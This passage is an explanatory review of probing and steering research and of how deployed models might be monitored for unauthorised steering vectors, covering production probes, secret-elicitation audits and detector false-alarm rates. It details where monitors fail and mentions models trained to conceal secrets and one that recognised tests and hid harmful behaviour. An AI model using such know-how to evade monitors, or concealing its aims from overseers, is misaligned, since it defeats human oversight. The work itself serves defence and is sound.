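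The same argument makes a probe's success less impressive. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if different inputs always give different vectors, a model's vectors contain exactly as much information about a label as the original sentence does. A prompt that names France already determines the answer "Paris", so in this sense the vectors contain the answer as soon as they contain the country, before the model has retrieved anything.

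For steering, then, the useful question is what information is easy to extract from the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues suggest comparing a probe's score with the score from a reduced version of the vector, such as the word's identity alone. When they did this for part-of-speech tagging with BERT, another older language model, the full vectors gave higher estimates than the reduced version in only five of eleven languages.

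*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another method, which scores a probe by how compactly it lets us encode the labels. The score reflects the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy, and unlike selectivity, it doesn't require careful tuning of probe size.

Selectivity can itself mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that prompts the language model for the label instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective method tested, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity probably misleads here because it assumes that only the probe can contribute to the score on random tags. The vectors can contribute too, because they encode the word's identity, which determines its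 random tag.

So high selectivity is good evidence that a probe has found something in the vectors, while low selectivity is usually inconclusive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also treats low selectivity as inconclusive, but Nadaf treats it as evidence that the information is missing.

### Nadaf's probe

Nadaf's probe has two layers, with 1,024 hidden units between them and one output for every token in the vocabulary. On Llama, it has about 135 million trained parameters. He trained a probe and a control probe for each of the twelve tasks at every second layer of all six models, for a total of 1,272 settings.

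He used 80% of the inputs for training and kept 20% for testing. All eight prompts about the same country went into the same group, so no test country appeared in the training data. For capitals, this gave 72 countries for training and 18 for testing, or 144 test prompts. In the control task, he gave each country a random answer from the task's list and used that answer in all eight prompts.

A probe passed if the right token was among its top ten on at least 10% of test prompts and its selectivity was at least 0.05. The table shows the layer where the real probe scored highest, with the control score from that layer.

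| Model | Task | Lens | Probe | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe passes** | | | | | |
| Gemma instruct | First letter | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | +0.57 |
| Llama base | Capitals | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | +0.27 |
| Llama base | Hypernyms | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 | +0.26 |
| Llama instruct | First letter | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | +0.18 |
| Mistral instruct | Capitals | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | +0.11 |
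| **Probe fails** | | | | | |
| Llama base | First letter | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | +0.02 |
| Mistral instruct | Synonyms | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | +0.01 |
| Gemma instruct | Object colours | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.05 |
| Llama base | Object colours | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.06 |
| Mistral instruct | Object colours | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | −0.10 |

Without the control, Nadaf would have counted the colour task as a success on all six models. The real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, but the control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that lists the common ones for every object will almost always include the right one.

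Nadaf's control measures something different from Hewitt and Liang's. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, most test words also appeared in training, so a probe could score well on random tags by memorising them. Nadaf splits the data by input, so memorising the random answer for France doesn't help with a country that appears only in the test. The control therefore mainly shows how well a probe can do by guessing common answers.

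### Are the remaining five cases really invisible?

A probe can't score above 1, so its selectivity can't exceed 1 minus the control score. For colours on the instruction-tuned Mistral, that limit is 0.015. Even a probe that got every colour right would have failed, because the pass mark is 0.05. The limit is 0.066 on the instruction-tuned Gemma and 0.118 on base Llama, so a perfect probe would have passed on both, but only narrowly on Gemma.

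The real limit may be even lower. On four of the six models the colour probe scored exactly 0.882, the score for getting 15 of the 17 test objects right in every template. If the colours of the other two objects never appeared in training, no probe could have learned to name them, and 0.882 would be the highest possible score. Every control scored at least that much, so none of the six models could then have passed. Either way, the three colour cases provide almost no evidence about whether the models represented the right colour.

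Synonyms have the opposite problem. There are many possible answers, and splitting by input can leave a test word's synonym out of the training data. The probe has a separate output for each token, and training lowers the outputs of tokens that are never correct, so the probe learns to leave those synonyms out of its top ten. The synonym probe scored below 0.10 on all six models, including the five where the plain lens had passed.

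Only the first-letter case on base Llama is a reasonable test. There are at most 26 answers, most of which should appear in training, and the control score of 0.309 is low enough for a probe to beat clearly. The probe got only 3 more of the 136 prompts right than the control did, but getting one more test word right in all eight templates would have raised its score by 0.059, enough to pass. With only 17 test words, it is hard to conclude that the information is absent.

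The probe also fails in many cases where we know that the answer can be read.

| Model | Task | Lens | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Plurals | 0.700 | 0.056 |
| Gemma base | Capitals | 0.933 | 0.000 |
| Gemma instruct | Plurals | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| Mistral base | Past tenses | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The plain lens, which needs no training, passed in 61 of the 72 combinations of model and task. The probe failed its own test in 41 of those 61, or about two thirds. Nadaf argues that a stronger decoder can only recover more than a weaker one, which would be true of a perfectly trained decoder but was not true of this probe.

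Much of this is because the probe was tested on answers it had not seen in training. On both Gemma models, it scored exactly zero for capitals, Spanish translations, past tenses and plurals, where nearly every input has its own answer. It did best on hypernyms and first letters, where answers repeat. Nadaf reports that 426 of 591 probes that fitted their training data almost perfectly scored below 0.10 on new inputs, and attributes this to memorising. But a probe that had learned a real pattern could show the same drop if the test answers were new to it.

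Each probe also got only 30 training updates. On base Llama, the median final training loss was 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 9% for the right training answer. Nadaf says that all probes converged, but he reports checking only that their losses and scores were finite. Many of the probes probably hadn't learned their training data, let alone a pattern that would carry over to new inputs.

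### Did the five successes find a nonlinear code?

The strongest result is for first letters on the instruction-tuned Gemma. The probe ranked the right letter in its top ten for 124 of 136 prompts, compared with 47 for the control. Guessing is unlikely to explain this. The base version of Gemma gave a similar result (0.860 compared with 0.397).

However, this result doesn't show that the information has a nonlinear form, because Nadaf never trained a linear probe on the same data. The logit lens applies a fixed projection, and his tuned lens could only scale and shift each number, so a trained linear probe might have done as well as the nonlinear one. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe was only 0.1 points behind the nonlinear probe.

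An even simpler explanation is that the lens score for this task may have used the wrong token, "A" instead of " A". A trained probe doesn't have this problem because it learns to match whatever the vector contains to the labels it is given, so it could score well just by mapping " A" to "A". The best layer was 38 of 42, close to the output, which fits this explanation.

The other four successes are less secure, partly because of how Nadaf chose the random labels. Hewitt and Liang drew theirs in proportion to how often each real tag occurs. Nadaf describes drawing them uniformly from the task's set of labels. If that set lists each answer once, the control removes one of the shortcuts it is meant to measure, which is guessing common labels.

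For example, suppose a hypernym task has ten categories and 60% of the words are animals. A probe that always predicts "animal" scores 0.60 on the real labels. If the random labels are drawn evenly from the ten categories, any fixed prediction is right about 10% of the time. The selectivity is then 0.50, although the probe has learned nothing about any particular word. If the random labels kept the real frequencies, both probes would score about 0.60 and the selectivity would be zero.

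Guessing common categories could have inflated the hypernym score on base Llama. A probe that only guesses this way should score about the same on every model. The six hypernym scores range from 0.441 to 0.941, so the highest probably reflect information in the activations. But base Llama has the lowest score, and it is the only model on which the lens had missed hypernyms. The first-letter result on the instruction-tuned Llama has a similar weakness, because the ten most common initials cover well over half of English words.

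For capitals on base Llama, the probe did best at layer 2 of 32. Nadaf takes this to mean that the residual stream contains the capital almost from the start, but it would be surprising if the model had looked up the capital within two layers. The probe had never seen the 18 test countries, so it could only name a capital whose first token also began another capital in the training data, as "San" begins both San José and San Salvador. It could raise its score by guessing common first tokens, or by learning that Spanish-speaking countries often have capitals starting with "San", even if the residual stream did not contain the capital. Printing the probe's top ten predictions for each test country would show whether it gives nearly the same list every time.

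The small samples make these results harder to judge. For capitals on the instruction-tuned Mistral, the probe was right on 17 of 144 prompts, and those 17 could come from as few as three countries. Nadaf also picked the layer where the real probe did best and took the control score from the same layer, so the real score is the highest of 16 or 21 attempts and the control score comes from one.

### A probe that keeps the model's unembedding

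Billa's residual probe avoids the problem of unseen answers. It uses a small network $f$ with 512 hidden units to correct the vector, and then applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\hat{h}_\ell = h_\ell + f(h_\ell), \qquad \text{scores} = W_U \cdot \text{Norm}_{\text{final}}(\hat{h}_\ell)$$

The unembedding already has a row for every token, including answers that never appear in training. If $f$ learns a general correction, such as rotating the vector into the last layer's coordinates, it can make those answers readable too. But Nadaf's probe has to learn each answer's output from scratch.

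On Gemma-2-2B, Billa's probe gave the right answer as its top token much more often than the lens did, and in three families it did so much earlier.

| Prompts | Model's own accuracy | Best lens accuracy | Best probe accuracy | Probe first above 0.5 | Lens first above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.778 | 0.711 | 0.954 | layer 1 | layer 19 |
| Arithmetic | 0.657 | 0.686 | 0.904 | layer 11 | layer 21 |
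| Word changes | 0.623 | 0.512 | 0.647 | layer 19 | layer 18 |
| Analogies | 0.716 | 0.451 | 0.629 | layer 20 | layer 17 |
| Geography | 0.601 | 0.280 | 1.000 | layer 7 | layer 22 |

For geography, the probe answered every prompt correctly, while the model was right on 60.1%. The model may encode answers that it doesn't output, or the probe may have learned the answers in training. Billa's paper doesn't mention a control task for this probe, although it credits the logit lens with avoiding the selectivity problems of trained probes.

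It is also unclear whether Billa tested the probe on new prompts. Billa trained it on 80% of the prompts, but the formula for its accuracy averages over all of them. If Billa scored it that way, 80% of the test prompts were also training prompts. The probe can't have memorised all of those, because its accuracy would then be at least 0.8 in every family, and it is well below that for word changes and analogies. Still, a score of 1.000 is much weaker evidence if the probe was trained on most of the answers.

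Testing on the held-out 20% would not be enough if related prompts were in both the training and test sets. The next item in "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," depends only on "Wednesday", and other prompts can end with the same word. The probe could learn from those prompts that Thursday follows Wednesday, even if the model had not yet computed it. That would explain how the probe passes 0.5 at layer 1, long before the lens shows anything. To test this, we could pair each item with a random successor, such as "April" after "Wednesday", and see whether the probe learns these pairs just as easily.

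Part of the gap may have a linear explanation, since Billa's tuned lens, which can only make a linear correction, already reached 0.698 for geography at layer 22.

In Billa's tables, the probe never scores above 0.647 for word changes or 0.629 for analogies, and it passes 0.5 only at layers 19 and 20. These scores contradict Billa's claim that the probe scores above 0.7 in every family at layer 15. For these two families, there is little sign that an answer stays hidden from the lens for many layers.

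Billa's linear classifier separated target prompts from the rest with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but that figure should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting that a prompt is not a target. For sequences, only 10 of the 433 prompts have the target answer, "November", so always predicting "not November" is right 97.7% of the time. For geography, the same strategy is right 90.1% of the time. The reported accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the classifier could pick out the target prompts, at least for sequences.

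### Information can be present without being used

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. Suppose we add a fourth number, $x_4$, to the earlier model with three numbers. It is 1 when the prompt is about France and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. A probe could identify prompts about France perfectly from $x_4$, yet changing $x_4$ would have no effect on the output.

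Conversely, the third number, $x_3$, could be 0 in every ordinary run, even though adding 2 to it makes the later layer produce "Paris". A probe trained on ordinary runs could learn nothing from $x_3$, so it would find a different direction from the one the steering vector uses.

A steering vector can also combine the two. If we add 1 to $x_4$ and 2 to $x_3$, the probe reports France and the model answers "Paris". The whole effect on the answer comes through $x_3$, which the model doesn't normally use, even though the model appears to have read $x_4$. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied this kind of illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, which Nadaf cites as evidence that steering can work through "dormant pathways", separate from where the information appears to be.

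Nadaf also cites *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), which studies the features that sparse autoencoders find. Some features respond when a concept appears in the input, and others push the output towards the concept when a researcher turns them up. According to Nadaf's summary, the same feature rarely does both. A feature chosen because it detects a concept well would therefore often steer badly.

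For function vectors, this means finding "Paris" with a probe wouldn't explain how the vector works. Nadaf concludes from his five successes that the vectors act through a part of the residual stream that a nonlinear probe can read. But he never applied the probes to a steered run, and he didn't test whether the vector changes the information they read or whether the model depends on that information.

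### What a convincing test would include

The right control depends on the shortcut a probe could take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by identifying which step a state came from.

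The first control gives all the states from a step the same random label, to measure how much the step alone can explain. The second shuffles the real labels among states from the same step, so a probe can't beat it just by knowing the step. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control. The average advantage on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.284, on a measure of how reliably a probe ranks a success above a failure, where guessing scores 0.5.

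A study of steering would need several checks of this kind:

1. **Shuffled labels with the real frequencies.** Each common answer should stay as common as before. It would also help to report how well one can do by always giving the most frequent training answers, which requires no probe at all.
2. **New inputs with familiar answers.** If "banana" is in the test set, another yellow object should be in the training set. This is impossible for most capitals, because each belongs to only one country. For those, the probe could keep the model's unembedding, as Billa's does, or predict something that repeats, such as the capital's continent.
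3. **A score that leaves room for success.** With eight equally common colours, counting only the top answer would put guessing at 0.125 instead of close to 1.
4. **A linear probe trained on the same data.** Only a clear advantage over it would suggest that the information has a nonlinear form.
5. **Steered runs and random vectors of equal length.** If the probe finds "Paris" after we add a capitals vector, it should not do so equally often after we add a random one.
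6. **A causal test.** Researchers should change what the probe reads and check whether the model's answer changes with it.

For capitals, the causal test could use two steered runs, one about France and one about Japan. At the layer where the probe succeeded, the researcher would copy from the Japan run into the France run only the part of the vector that the probe relies on. If the model then answers "Tokyo", it can use that information. To rule out a dormant pathway, the researcher would also replace that part with its average in each ordinary steered run. If the model still names the right capitals, the vector must be working mainly through something else.

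## What does this mean for monitoring a deployed model?

Vocabulary projections can't dependably detect steering in a deployed model, though there is little evidence on how often they would miss it. Nadaf tested whether the right answer appeared in the lens reading, not whether a monitor could tell steered runs from normal ones. The monitors that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described use trained probes to look for harmful requests and replies. Lenses have a better record in audits, where researchers try to find out what a model has learned to conceal.

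### Who can add a steering vector?

An ordinary user can't add a steering vector to a deployed model, because a chat window or a standard programming interface gives no way to edit the activations directly. The user's text reaches the model as tokens, and the model computes every later vector from those tokens and its weights. A user can still change the activations by choosing different words, and five worked examples in a prompt can have much the same effect as a function vector. But those examples remain in the transcript, where anyone who has it can read them.

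Adding a vector requires control over the software that runs the model. The developer has that control and may steer the model, for example to make refusals more reliable. Anyone who hosts a model with published weights, such as Llama or Gemma, also has it, including companies that sell access. An intruder or employee who altered the serving software without permission could also add a vector. They might also control any monitor on the same machine, so a check against tampering has to run somewhere they can't change it.

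### Three different jobs

| Job | What the person checking knows | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an intended vector | The vector, the layer and the behaviour it should cause | The behaviour changes as planned and little else does |
| Detecting an unauthorised vector | Which model should be running, but not the vector | Steered runs raise an alarm and normal runs don't |
| Reading hidden aims | Perhaps only that the model may be concealing something | The auditor finds out what it is |

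Developers who steer a model themselves can test the steered model on prompts. Nadaf found that a vector's accuracy on its own prompt template predicted its accuracy on other templates, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 on the six models. Once the task was known, the similarity between two templates' vectors added almost nothing to the prediction.

Such tests should compare individual prompts as well as averages. Steering almost never lowered a task's average accuracy in Nadaf's experiments, but Nadaf notes that it can still push individual answers the wrong way. For example, a vector that corrects 30 answers out of 100 and makes 10 others wrong raises accuracy by 20 points, so the average doesn't reveal the 10 new errors.

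Finding an unauthorised steering vector is harder, because the person looking doesn't know which behaviour to test. Hidden aims are a different problem, since they usually come from training and there may be no vector to find.

### Is vocabulary projection blind to steering?

The abstract of Nadaf's paper on the ICML website says that vocabulary-projection tools cannot detect function-vector interventions "on the most widely deployed model families". The full paper's discussion says more cautiously that monitoring with these tools "may miss" such interventions.

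The claim refers to Llama and Gemma, but the experiments used only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and many deployed models are much larger. Nadaf acknowledges that larger models may represent information in a form closer to what the unembedding reads, which would narrow the gap. All the tasks had short answers and all the vectors were differences of means, so the results may not extend to long replies or to vectors made in other ways.

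A more basic problem is that Nadaf's score doesn't measure whether steering can be detected, because it is based only on the right answer. A monitor needs only to find some difference between steered and unsteered runs, such as a rise in words about cities or a small shift across thousands of tokens. Nadaf's nonlinear probes don't test this either, because he trained none of them to tell steered runs from unsteered ones.

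A high score wouldn't make the lens a good monitor either, because the lens can show "cold" after "The opposite of hot is" both in a steered model and in an unsteered model that is answering correctly. To tell these cases apart, the monitor would need an unsteered run of the same prompt, and anyone who can produce that run can compare the activations directly, without translating them into words.

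### What do developers run in production?

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. They write that their findings informed the deployment of such probes in the versions of Gemini that the public uses.

Probes add little computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. For each token in the prompt, the probe turns the vector from a layer near the middle of the model into a score. It then combines the scores into one number for the whole prompt, and the system can intervene if that number exceeds a threshold.

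Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones, partly because of how they combined token scores. Suppose ten tokens in a 10,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.005, so the suspicious passage barely affects the result. MultiMax, one of the new designs, uses the highest score instead, 5. This example is simplified, since the actual probe takes the highest score from each of several sets and adds them up.

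Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the uncertain ones go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower error rate than using either method alone, although the error bars are wide. They report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic tested for detecting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange with the model and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a shadow deployment, where the system ran alongside real traffic without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of the traffic. The previous generation had refused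 0.38%.

Neither system, as described, includes a vocabulary projection. We can't infer much about the industry from this, because companies don't publish everything they run. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents the Jacobian lens as a tool for safety audits, not as a production monitor.

These probes aren't steering detectors either. They are trained to separate harmful text from harmless text, and a steering vector doesn't change the user's request. A probe might still react when a vector makes the model write something harmful, but it would be detecting the harmful reply, not the steering.

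### Audits in which the lens helped

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Some versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Others answered questions as if they knew the user's gender. A version of Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions that appeared in the prompt only in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance.

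A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret from a prompt and the audited model's reply. In some trials, it also received the tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at an intermediate layer. On ordinary prompts, having these tokens raised the auditor's success rate in most settings.

As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor lens readings from the original models, which had never learned the secrets. These readings didn't help, apart from a small benefit for the encoded instructions, which the original Llama could already partly decode. The improvement therefore came from information about the secrets, not just from giving the auditor more words to guess from.

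The lens was less useful when the prompt asked for the secret directly. A model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. Every method was largely ineffective at uncovering the secret word from these prompts. For the other two secrets, the most successful method needed no access to activations. The researchers wrote the start of a reply that led up to revealing the secret, then let the model continue. With this method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time.

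The training data also affected the results. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models only on examples related to the secrets. This left unusually strong traces in the activations, which made the lens look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They later mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples to prevent this.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models finetuned for a narrow speciality, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice, with their original versions. They ran each pair on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

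They then translated these differences into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope. Patchscope inserts a vector into a prompt that repeats words in pairs and records which word the model predicts next, so the later layers can process the vector before it is translated into a word. Patchscope gave more relevant words than the logit lens. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, and its top Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

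An auditing agent based on GPT-5 used these word lists to guess what each model had learned. It also received text that each model produced when the researchers steered it with the activation difference.

| Auditing agent | Finds the broad subject | Gets most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists and steered text, up to 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Word lists and steered text, no questions | 82% | 24% |
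| Ordinary replies only, up to 50 questions to the models | 39% | 1% |

The comparison doesn't show how much the word lists alone contributed, because the successful agents also had the steered text. The traces also weakened when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. When half the training data was unrelated, no agent did better on average than naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace, so a hidden aim that emerged from varied training would probably be much harder to find.

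*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, gives one of its auditing agents a logit lens that shows only the positions where the reading at layer 50 differs sharply from the model's final prediction. The filter is sensible because elsewhere the lens would mostly show what the auditor can already see in the output.

The Jacobian lens has also turned up words that matter for safety. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that didn't appear in the reply. Others, such as "fake" and "fictional", suggested that the model recognised the situation as a test. Removing the representations behind these words sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. This is better evidence than the words alone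 because it shows that the representations affected what the model did.

These audits show that a lens can help when the secret corresponds to a few words and the model is using it. They don't show whether a lens would reveal an unauthorised steering vector.

### What could detect an unauthorised vector?

| Method | What it can detect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | Changes in the model's answers | Answers from a trusted copy, or earlier answers |
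| Integrity check | Altered weights or serving code | Signed records or trusted hardware |
| Reference run | Changes in activations larger than rounding noise | A trusted copy and the served activations |
| Detector trained on steered runs | Vectors similar to its training examples | Examples of steering |
| Activation oracle | Concepts it can describe correctly | Access to activations and a second model |
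| The model's own report | Some injected concepts | A question put to the steered model |

#### Comparing answers

One behavioural test, model equality testing, collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the weights. It then measures whether answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. If $k$ measures the similarity of two texts, $x$ and $x'$ come from the service, and $y$ and $y'$ come from the trusted copy, the difference is

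$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

If all three averages are 0.8, the difference is zero. If the average similarity between the sources falls to 0.5, the difference is 0.6. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security checks for hosted models, reports that this test had a median power of 77.4% across a range of distortions, using about ten samples per prompt. Power is the share of real differences that a test detects. Customers need the weights to run the test without the provider's help. With a closed model, they can only compare new answers with old ones.

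*DiFR* (2025) describes a more sensitive check that replays the service's output on a trusted implementation. Within 300 output tokens, it distinguished models with weights stored at 4-bit precision from the reference almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing). A steering vector strong enough to change many answers might be just as easy to detect, but this result may not apply to steering because lower precision affects the whole model.

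A failed comparison doesn't prove that a model was steered. Some companies hosting Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on a rough measure of how the model used tools. Settings and software errors can cause differences like this.

#### Checking the code and the calculation

Steering doesn't change the weights, so checking the weight files would not detect it. An integrity check also has to cover the code that runs the model. *EigenAI* (2026) proposes specifying the exact software package by its digital fingerprint, signing a receipt for each request, and using hardware that can certify which code it has loaded. A changed fingerprint reveals altered code without requiring anyone to interpret the activations. However, the check would still pass if the approved code already contained a steering vector.

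A reference run checks the calculation itself. In the method from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations entering and leaving each block of layers, with a cryptographic fingerprint. The client can then choose a block, recompute it in a protected part of a processor and compare the results. *From Models to Services* describes a related method, TOPLOC, which compares compact fingerprints of the activations and tolerates small rounding differences between machines.

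These methods work whether or not a vector translates into words. If the trusted run and the served run process the same tokens, their activations at the injection layer differ by the added vector, $\alpha v$. In the earlier model with three numbers, a direct comparison would reveal the 2 that steering added to the third number, even though the unnormalised lens reading stayed the same. In a real model, the difference only has to be larger than the rounding noise. However, the comparison requires repeating part of the calculation, and the provider has to cooperate.

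#### Training a detector on steered runs

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven language models to report whether someone had added a concept vector and to name the concept. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 new ones, usually adding the vector about two thirds of the way through the model. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. Before fine-tuning, it had detected 7.9%. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

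The main results show no false alarms on clean runs for any model. But in another test of Gemma 2 9B at the same layer, the false-alarm rate was 4% to 6%, depending on the token position. The paper's main text doesn't explain this difference, which matters a great deal for a monitor that checks millions of runs.

Detection also depended on how strong the vector was. On Gemma, it was close to zero below a strength of 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2. Rivera and Africa explain such a sharp rise with a simple model of the best possible detector for a known vector $v$:

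$$s = v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu), \qquad \text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

Here $s$ is the detector's score, $\mu$ is the activation we expect for the prompt, and $\Sigma$ describes how normal activations vary around it. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the distance between the average scores of steered and normal runs, in standard deviations. If the variation is bell-shaped and we allow 1% false alarms, the detector catches about 37% of steered runs at an SNR of 2 and 95% at an SNR of 4. Doubling the steering strength raises the SNR from 2 to 4.

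This detector has to be given the vector to look for, which a real monitor usually wouldn't have. Rivera and Africa therefore tested their fine-tuned detector on vectors made by other methods, after scaling them to the same length.

| How the test vector was made | Cosine similarity to the training method's vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means (used in training) | 1.000 | 89% |
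| Difference between cluster centres | 0.913 | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.287 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.241 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 0% |

The detector had learned to recognise certain directions, not steering in general. Function vectors might be far from those directions because the training vectors all represented particular concepts, not tasks.

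Early injection is another problem. When Rivera and Africa trained and tested models with vectors injected a quarter of the way through, Llama 3 8B detected only 35% of them, and Gemma claimed to detect one in every run, including unsteered runs. Some of Nadaf's most effective function vectors are injected even earlier.

Fine-tuning also damaged the models. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the fine-tuning at 90% strength kept detection high and recovered part of the loss. The fine-tuned models were also easier to steer towards wrong answers, with the success rate for Gemma rising from 14.1% to 39.6%.

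A separate probe trained on steered and unsteered runs would avoid these side effects because it would leave the model unchanged. It would still have to be shown to work on kinds of steering vectors that weren't in its training data.

#### Describing activations in sentences

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It can answer in sentences instead of only ranking single tokens. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested oracles on the secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues. The oracles recovered hidden information even though they were trained on quite different tasks.

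Activation oracles' answers aren't reliable enough to serve as an alarm. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), four oracles answered correctly on between 17% and 65% of samples. An auditor would need to know which answers to trust, but according to the paper, current oracles lack a calibrated measure of confidence. More training doesn't necessarily help, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts it should be able to find.

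#### Asking the model itself

Some models can report an injected concept without special training, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with "lightning". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) ran 100 trials for each of 500 concepts to measure how much this depends on the concept. The average detection rate was 38.2%, but the model it tested detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. Garlic and thunderstorms were easy to detect, while irony, karma and pillows were not.

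False alarms were rare in several of these studies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rate of essentially zero for production versions of Claude, but fairly high rates for base models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model raised no false alarms in 30 unsteered runs and a Llama model raised none in 50. These samples are so small that even with no false alarms in 50 runs, the true rate could be almost 6% (at 95% confidence).

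The wording of the prompt can greatly change the result. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was 75.2% accurate at reporting injections with one prompt. Adding a document that encouraged introspection lowered its accuracy to 37.9%, mainly because the model then reported an injection in 97% of clean runs. The trial number can matter too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no false alarms in trials numbered 1 to 10, but mentioning "Trial 30" reliably made the model report apples.

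Models also often detect that something is wrong but name the wrong concept. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether they are observing their own internal states or only reacting to an irregularity. Such a reaction would be enough to trigger a monitor's alarm, but unusual prompts might then trigger it too.

Some of the best evidence that a vocabulary projection could help detect steering comes from *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. When models in that paper answered that they had noticed nothing, the logit lens still showed a detection signal well above the control, though the signal faded in the late layers. A monitor could therefore ask the model about injections and read the intermediate layers as well as the answer. However, the evidence concerns injected concepts, not function vectors, and anyone building such a monitor would also need to measure its false-alarm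 rate.

### What false alarms do when steering is rare

Suppose a service handles a million runs and 1 in 10,000 is steered. A monitor catches 90% of the steered runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the normal ones.

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Steered | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (about 0.9%) are real, so someone investigating them would find about 111 false alarms for every real one. The monitor still helps narrow the search, because a flagged run is about 90 times as likely to be steered as a run picked at random.

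Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. Catching every steered run would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0%. Cutting false alarms to 0.05% of normal runs, the same as the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, would raise it to about 15%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate was that low, researchers would need about 33,000 normal runs with no false alarms, compared with the 30 or 50 runs in the study of Qwen and Llama.

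Steering is easier to detect if it affects every run on a server. Out of 1,000 runs, a normal server would produce about 10 alarms and a steered one about 900, so counting alarms for each server would quickly reveal the steering.

When steering is rarer, a monitor that uses little compute could select runs for a check that uses more, much as Google's and Anthropic's systems escalate uncertain or suspicious cases. In the example, the service would have to repeat only the 10,089 flagged runs on a trusted copy of the model, about 1% of its traffic. Comparing activations directly could then separate the 90 steered runs from the false alarms, but it would not recover the 10 steered runs that the first monitor missed.
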